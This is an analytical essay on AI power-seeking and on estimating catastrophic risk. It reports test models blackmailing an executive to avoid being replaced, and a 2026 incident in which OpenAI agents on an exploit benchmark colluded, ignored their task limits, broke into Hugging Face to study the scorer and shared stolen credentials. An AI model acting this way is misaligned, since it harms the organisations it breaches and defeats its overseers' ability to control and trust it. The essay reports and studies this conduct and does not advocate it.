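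Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. For some models, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans was enough alone to produce harmful behaviour. Instructions not to cause such harm reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

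The scenario makes blackmail a fairly obvious move, since it supplies a secret and a deadline and closes off most other ways to prevent the replacement. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the story. But if Claude Opus 4 had been playing a part for the testers, we would expect it to blackmail more often when it suspected a test. Instead, it did so 6.5% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real. However, the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to suspect a test could also have made it behave better.

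*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) looked for several of Bostrom's instrumental goals. It compared models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as o1, to models adjusted using people's judgements. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency to pursue these goals. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. These scenarios were also invented, so the same doubt about storytelling applies.

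These experiments show that models can find and use harmful means to an end, but they are weak evidence about how often models would do so in ordinary use, because researchers designed the situations to bring the behaviour out.

### What does reward do to a model?

The prediction by He and colleagues raises the question of how training with rewards affects a system's goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people often get this wrong. A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. When a network's actions receive a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the processes inside the network that produced those actions. This can happen without the network representing the reward or having it as a goal.

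If developers reward a machine for every parcel it sorts correctly, it could learn to want correctly sorted parcels, learn to want an empty conveyor belt, or just pick up many habits that work well on parcels. All of these earn the same reward in training. A machine that wanted sorted parcels might avoid a chance to seize control of its reward signal, since that would distract it from the parcels. Similarly, people may avoid a drug because they know how much they would come to want it.

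Turner's argument undermines the inference from "developers rewarded X" to "the system will do anything to get X", but it allows for systems that do pursue reward. If a model thinks during training about how its work will be graded, and those thoughts lead to higher scores, the training algorithm will strengthen them too. This is more likely when the model is capable enough to work out how the grading works, the tasks are long, and the grading has flaws the model can find. Turner's argument therefore doesn't justify expecting harmless goals, but it does give researchers a reason to study what each training run has reinforced.

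### Goals in ordinary language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models are safer than agents that learn their goals entirely from rewards. The agents they describe store their beliefs, goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to reason about them. Researchers had used this design to run a simulated town, where they could write down a goal for a character, such as throwing a Valentine's Day party.

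This would help with two problems from earlier in the argument. A language model can already predict that someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't want the tumours that Russell's system gave people, so nobody has to list every harm to avoid. People can also read the agent's plan and stop the agent if its plan looks dangerous.

Both advantages depend on the sentences controlling what the agent does. An agent can know what a user means without doing it, just as Dung's unmoved professor can give moral advice without following it. The blackmailing models had readable plans and often acknowledged in writing that their actions were unethical.

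Since 2023, developers have also begun using reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, so an agent's habits come partly from what earned rewards in training and not only from the goal in its instructions. The advantage of being able to read an agent's reasoning may be shrinking too. Levine notes that new models are increasingly able to reason without writing their thoughts down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

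In July 2026, AI agents with written instructions broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, reaching a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had become "hyperfocused" on getting the solution to a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

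Two longer accounts came out in August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

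OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Each agent had to obtain a hidden code from a program through one specified weakness, and the instructions warned that any other method would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

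Most of the agents could already produce the code by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. So they attacked Hugging Face to look for records that might help them find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Whose goal was it?

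Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| To get the scorer's code, or information about it or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
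| To carry out an assignment or a share of the group's work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. OpenAI's first explanation therefore left out the more common motive. The figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications closely. Their analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

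The incident is clear evidence of instrumental reasoning. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and few seem to have valued the attack for its own sake. Two thirds wanted infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later, even if they had no specific plan for them. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources.

One agent reasoned much like an example in a decision theory textbook. It had prepared another way to interfere with the scoring, but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in under 5% of cases and might ruin its result in over 20%.

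The agents' behavior is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, which is about agents with very different final goals. These agents had different programs to attack, but they were all trying to get a pass from the same scorer, and they shared ideas about how to get one. Their agreement on means doesn't show what agents with unrelated goals would do.

Levine says that another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site, which is true for some of the agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. In another case, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a second agent posted the word "GO" and a deadline. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to work together might explain this obedience. But only 25 of the 100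 agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason, so most also had reasons of their own.

OpenAI instructed the agents to find a solution by the intended route, but they dropped that condition and tried to pass by any route. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. So although these agents understood the goal and limits stated in ordinary language, they did not adopt the goal their developers intended.

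### Nothing to lose

The agents' circumstances made cheating attractive. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. An agent with an impossible task fails if it follows the rules or gets caught cheating, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Salib and Goldstein's AI is in the same position because it expects to be deleted whatever it does.

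OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely by rewarding them when they do. If a pass is worth 1 to an agent, failure 0 and an honest report 0.3, the agent has reason to cheat only if its chance of success is above 30%. The reward for reporting also has to be hard to earn dishonestly, or agents will report difficult tasks as impossible.

In other ways the agents were unlike the theory's usual examples. Some ran experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results could help the others. An agent that valued only its own score or survival would have done this only if it had already given up on its task, as several had. One still had a very large budget left when others urged it to go ahead. It hesitated, decided its prospects were probably close to zero, and agreed. This fits the claim that survival is an instrumental goal, since the agent gave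 up its run when it no longer expected to gain much from continuing. It also suggests that training had not simply made each agent's own reward its goal.

Agents still observed some limits during the attack. A few refused to join at all. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. An expected utility maximiser that wanted only to pass would have compared the email's chance of success with its risks. Although they had already done worse, these two agents seem to have treated sending the email as something they shouldn't do.

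Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to warn a person, and only three to six that considered it. They found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer and get past security checks, but very little reasoning about hiding from people. This counts against reading the attack as an attempt to escape human control. However, their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

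### How much came from training?

The strongest evidence that longer reinforcement training makes systems behave more like the agents in the theory comes from OpenAI's review of the research model's training. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during a training run. OpenAI believes it began as a side effect of training agents to cooperate when they were supposed to.

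As Turner described, the algorithm strengthened whatever had led to high scores, which unfortunately included looking for ways around the test. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement *may* have contributed to the attack, and it didn't check this by retraining the model without the rewarded cheating. Some agents ran for days, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on their tasks. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, long runs make a model's errors less consistent. These agents did get in each other's way and misjudge the scorer, but hundreds of them pursued much the same aim throughout.

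The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate of attacks can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the fall comes from each. The pi agent's goal would not change if someone ran it in different software, though it might behave better if that software made success less likely.

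Reducing the rate of attacks a hundredfold is a large improvement for a single agent but offers less protection when tens of thousands run at once. If 700 agents would otherwise attack, seven still would. One agent can also help others, as in July, when an agent found working credentials and posted them where the others could use them.

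## How much should this reasoning change an estimate of catastrophic risk?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and several more things would have to happen before systems like them could disempower humanity. Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The names of the premises are Thorstad's.

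| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| *Possibility:* people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Engineering |
| *Incentives:* they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | Economics, engineering |
| *Alignment difficulty:* systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Engineering, decision theory |
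| *Power-seeking:* some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Decision theory, politics |
| *Disempowerment:* this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Strategy, politics |
| *Catastrophe:* that loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Ethics |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%.

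Decision theory matters most to the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. If power helps with most goals, useful goals that give a system no reason to seek it will be hard to find, and systems with other goals will tend to seek it. Carlsmith avoids relying on utility maximisation, so doubts about the coherence argument do little to weaken this version. Disempowerment depends partly on the takeover condition, but also on how people respond to early failures. The last premise is a moral claim, and Thorstad points out that someone could reject it, for example because they think creating people who wouldn't otherwise exist doesn't make the world better. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may be right in the end, but wants people to choose it knowingly.

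Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40% because developers don't need a system that would never seek power in any situation, which Carlsmith expects to be very hard to build. They need one that doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually encounter, and they can test it, monitor it and limit its abilities. The estimate for power-seeking is higher, at 65%, because it is conditional on alignment being difficult and people being tempted to deploy the systems anyway. It is not higher still partly because Carlsmith expects that smaller accidents would happen first and prompt people to act.

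The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind. It raises the estimate by making it more likely that alignment is difficult, but OpenAI's reaction lowers it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the incident.

### Which numbers matter most?

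The table illustrates how the total changes when some of Carlsmith's 2021 numbers change and the others stay the same. The results are not estimates.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Possibility and incentives certain | 9.9% |
| Power-seeking certain | 7.9% |
| Power-seeking lowered to 10% | 0.8% |
| Possibility and incentives certain, power-seeking lowered to 10% | 1.5% |
| Possibility and incentives certain, next three premises raised to 90% | 69% |

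How much this reasoning should change an estimate depends on how much the estimate already accounts for it. Even a perfect proof that such systems would seek power would raise Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 7.9%, because he already puts that probability at 65%. If the proof also made alignment difficulty certain, the total would be about 20%. A convincing opposing argument could bring it close to zero. Someone who had never considered instrumental convergence and gave power-seeking 10% could go from 0.8% to 5.1% by coming to accept Carlsmith's 65%.

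By the table's figures, certainty about possibility and incentives would bring the total only to 9.9%, so faster progress in AI can't by itself explain Carlsmith's revision to above 10%. Carlsmith must also have raised a later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the premises. The 2021 report suggested adding a percentage point or two for such catastrophes.

Carlsmith regards all these numbers as unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were most salient.

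### Is feasibility still in doubt?

The premises about possibility and incentives look far more secure than they did in 2021. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR measured how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. They found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

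AI systems are also speeding up their own development. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

Companies clearly want coding agents, which make and carry out plans, though they don't need to understand what power over people would let them do. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

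In the same evaluations, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the figure for March, but people remained central to the work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

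Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, but Carlsmith's premise allows until 2070. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection, which Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Carlsmith's premise requires only that systems be better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, not that they be omniscient or that intelligence have a single scale.

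If it is close to certain that such systems can be built and that people will have strong incentives to build them, most of the remaining disagreement is about what goals the systems will have, what they will do, and whether people will stop them in time. Carlsmith also assumed, when he put alignment difficulty at 40%, that researchers might have up to 50 years to make progress. If the systems arrive much sooner, that figure should probably rise.

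### Does multiplying the premises distort the answer?

Yudkowsky has argued that breaking a prediction into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to make it look too unlikely. People are often reluctant to call any step almost certain. If they give each of six steps 90%, the combined probability is 53%, but splitting each step in two and giving all 12 steps 90% lowers it to 28%, although the prediction hasn't changed. People may also forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps are true, and so set the later probabilities too low.

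The division into six premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently and adds the condition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to the longer version and chose the numbers to agree with it. He also points out that fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

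A more definite reason the product is too low is that some catastrophes don't need all six premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single multiplied chain hides differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen. It treats the risk of a sudden catastrophe separately from the risk of a permanent bad outcome without one, for instance because people gradually lose power, and adds the two together.

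The opposite worry is that several premises rest on the same assumption. Thorstad argues that the usual cases for alignment difficulty and for power-seeking both depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose instrumental convergence has a 50% chance of holding in the strong form the argument needs, and that each of these two premises has an 80% chance of being true if it holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

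| Way of estimating the chance that both premises are true | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat them as unrelated: 45% × 45% | 20% |
| Allow for the shared assumption: 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 1% | 32.5% |
| Take the shared assumption for granted: 80% × 80% | 64% |
| Reject the shared assumption: 10% × 10% | 1% |

The estimate is too low if the premises are treated as unrelated, and about twice as high as it should be if their shared assumption is taken for granted. Because the premises share an assumption, a single argument against it can also lower several of them at once. In the earlier table, lowering the power-seeking premise to 10% reduced Carlsmith's total to 0.8%. If the same argument also lowered the alignment difficulty premise to 10%, the total would be 0.2%.

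### Where do the authors disagree?

Experts' estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Kauk (2026) discusses in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. Their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so they are far from independent.

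Estimates vary partly because people are estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making them, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end of the range. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the conclusion in its title. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they helped write, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a Wikipedia list that puts Yudkowsky's probability above 95%.

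Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so it is fairer to compare it with Carlsmith's 9.9% than with his 5.1%. Reaching 95% from his last four premises would require assigning them probabilities that average nearly 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares first disagree with Carlsmith about alignment difficulty, because they think present methods are very likely to produce the wrong goals. They also disagree with him about disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks people might still regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, but some of the systems he considers are much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so part of this difference isn't a real disagreement.

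Bales and colleagues give no probability of their own. They say the arguments should be read as aiming for plausibility, not proof or very high probability, so they differ from Yudkowsky and Soares at almost every step. They are closer to Carlsmith, but think it is unsettled whether advanced systems will have goals at all. Eric Drexler, whom they cite, thinks people could and should build advanced AI without goals. His view casts doubt on the incentive to build AI with goals, but demand for agents that can carry out long tasks has weakened that doubt.

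Gallow disagrees with Carlsmith about how well the prediction of power-seeking is supported. Gallow thinks we can't conclude that an agent will probably seize power if we know nothing about its goals. But Carlsmith also appeals to how developers train systems, which Gallow's calculations don't address. Bales and colleagues make a similar point about Gallow's use of random desires.

Thorstad agrees with Gallow that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about the agents, but he is more optimistic about alignment. He expects training to rule out very bad goals, whereas Gallow's method treats good and bad goals alike. This is also where he mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. In one test, he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and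 gave sensible moral reasons, but a model can understand an objection and still not act on it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### From most possible goals to this agent's goal

Some arguments for a high probability of catastrophe start from the claim that most possible goals would be bad for people. To conclude that a particular agent will probably have a bad goal, we also need a *principle of indifference*, which says to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

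The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we know only that an agent would refuse to harm a person for fewer than *n* paperclips, that *n* is between one and a million, and that people are safe from the agent only if *n* is above 1,000. If every value of *n* is equally likely, the probability that the agent is safe is 99.9%. But we could instead treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that *n* is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100,000 and a million. Three of the six orders of magnitude are below 1,000, so the probability falls to 50%. We know equally little about *n* in both cases, and have no reason to prefer one description over the other.

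Gallow's even odds between any two acts also rest on a principle of indifference, because they come from treating an agent's values as symmetrical random draws. So it would be a mistake to reject the count of bad goals as arbitrary and then accept Gallow's even odds as a neutral estimate of the risk.

The count could still serve as a starting point if we then adjust it for what we know about training. Suppose one possible goal in a million is acceptable, and training makes each acceptable goal ten million times as likely as each unacceptable one. The odds of an acceptable goal are then about ten to one, or 91%. If training favours acceptable goals by a factor of only 100,000, the odds are one to ten, or 9%. From the count we can work out only how strongly training must favour acceptable goals for one to be likely. Thorstad disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether training favours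 them that strongly, and we can't settle that by counting goals.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

Some people think the exact probability hardly matters because so much is at stake. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is very unsure how large the risk is, but notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure depends on the size of the reduction, not the size of the risk, so lowering a risk from 50% to 49.9% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering one from 1% to 0.9%. A large risk that nobody can reduce gives no reason to spend money on reducing it.

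The same arithmetic can lead to conclusions that many people find absurd. Suppose a charity can either save 5,000 people for certain or lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the arithmetic favors it. If the charity also counts 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future, the arithmetic favors even a reduction of one in a trillion, which saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it gives up any certain benefit for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough one.

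One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities, but the ignored risks can add up to a serious one. If people ignore every risk below one in a million, a company could impose 1,000 separate risks of one in two million, which together amount to about one in 2,000. Another way is to let the total value of lives level off as their number grows, as utility did for the risk-averse agent. This is compatible with all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so rejecting fanaticism doesn't require giving up expected utility. But it implies that once enough lives are at stake, adding another billion makes almost no difference.

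The objection from fanaticism is powerful against anyone who says the duty to act would be just as strong if the probability were one in a trillion. Estimates that small are also too crude to rely on, because an action meant to lower the risk might as easily raise it by a similar amount. But the objection is weak against Carlsmith, whose estimate is 5% or more. Even the illustrative 0.8% is far larger than many risks that governments regulate. The objection becomes relevant again for a single donor or researcher, whose own effect on the probability may be tiny even when the overall risk is large.

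### Acting on a disputed probability

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI researchers are assigning probabilities to things they have no framework for estimating. This is a fair criticism of precise figures. But Carlsmith responds to such doubts by arguing that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even if they never state a forecast. A government that does nothing, for example, is betting that the risk is too small to justify the cost of reducing it.

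Policymakers don't need to agree on a figure. They only need to judge whether the risk is above the level at which a particular measure becomes worthwhile. If they go by expected value, and measure a policy's cost as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy, a policy is worth adopting when:

risk × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, but its downsides are as bad as a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 95% should both support it. If another policy would halve the risk but has downsides as bad as a 3% chance of catastrophe, it is worth adopting only if the risk is above 6%. Carlsmith's revised estimate is above that threshold and so supports the second policy, but his 2021 estimate is below it.

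The disagreement about probability matters most for expensive measures, such as an international agreement to stop building more capable systems. Bensinger and colleagues want a very aggressive response, while Thorstad thinks a much stronger argument is needed to justify the political attention the risk already receives. Thorstad also points out that doubts about the risk make spending on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. This is a reasonable objection to expensive measures, but a much weaker one to inexpensive measures such as testing how models respond to shutdown requests.

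Measures that provide information are useful whoever turns out to be right. Outsiders have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such reports would mainly help assess possibility, the least disputed of the engineering premises. To learn more about alignment difficulty and power-seeking, governments could also require companies to let outside investigators read their agents' transcripts after serious incidents, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.
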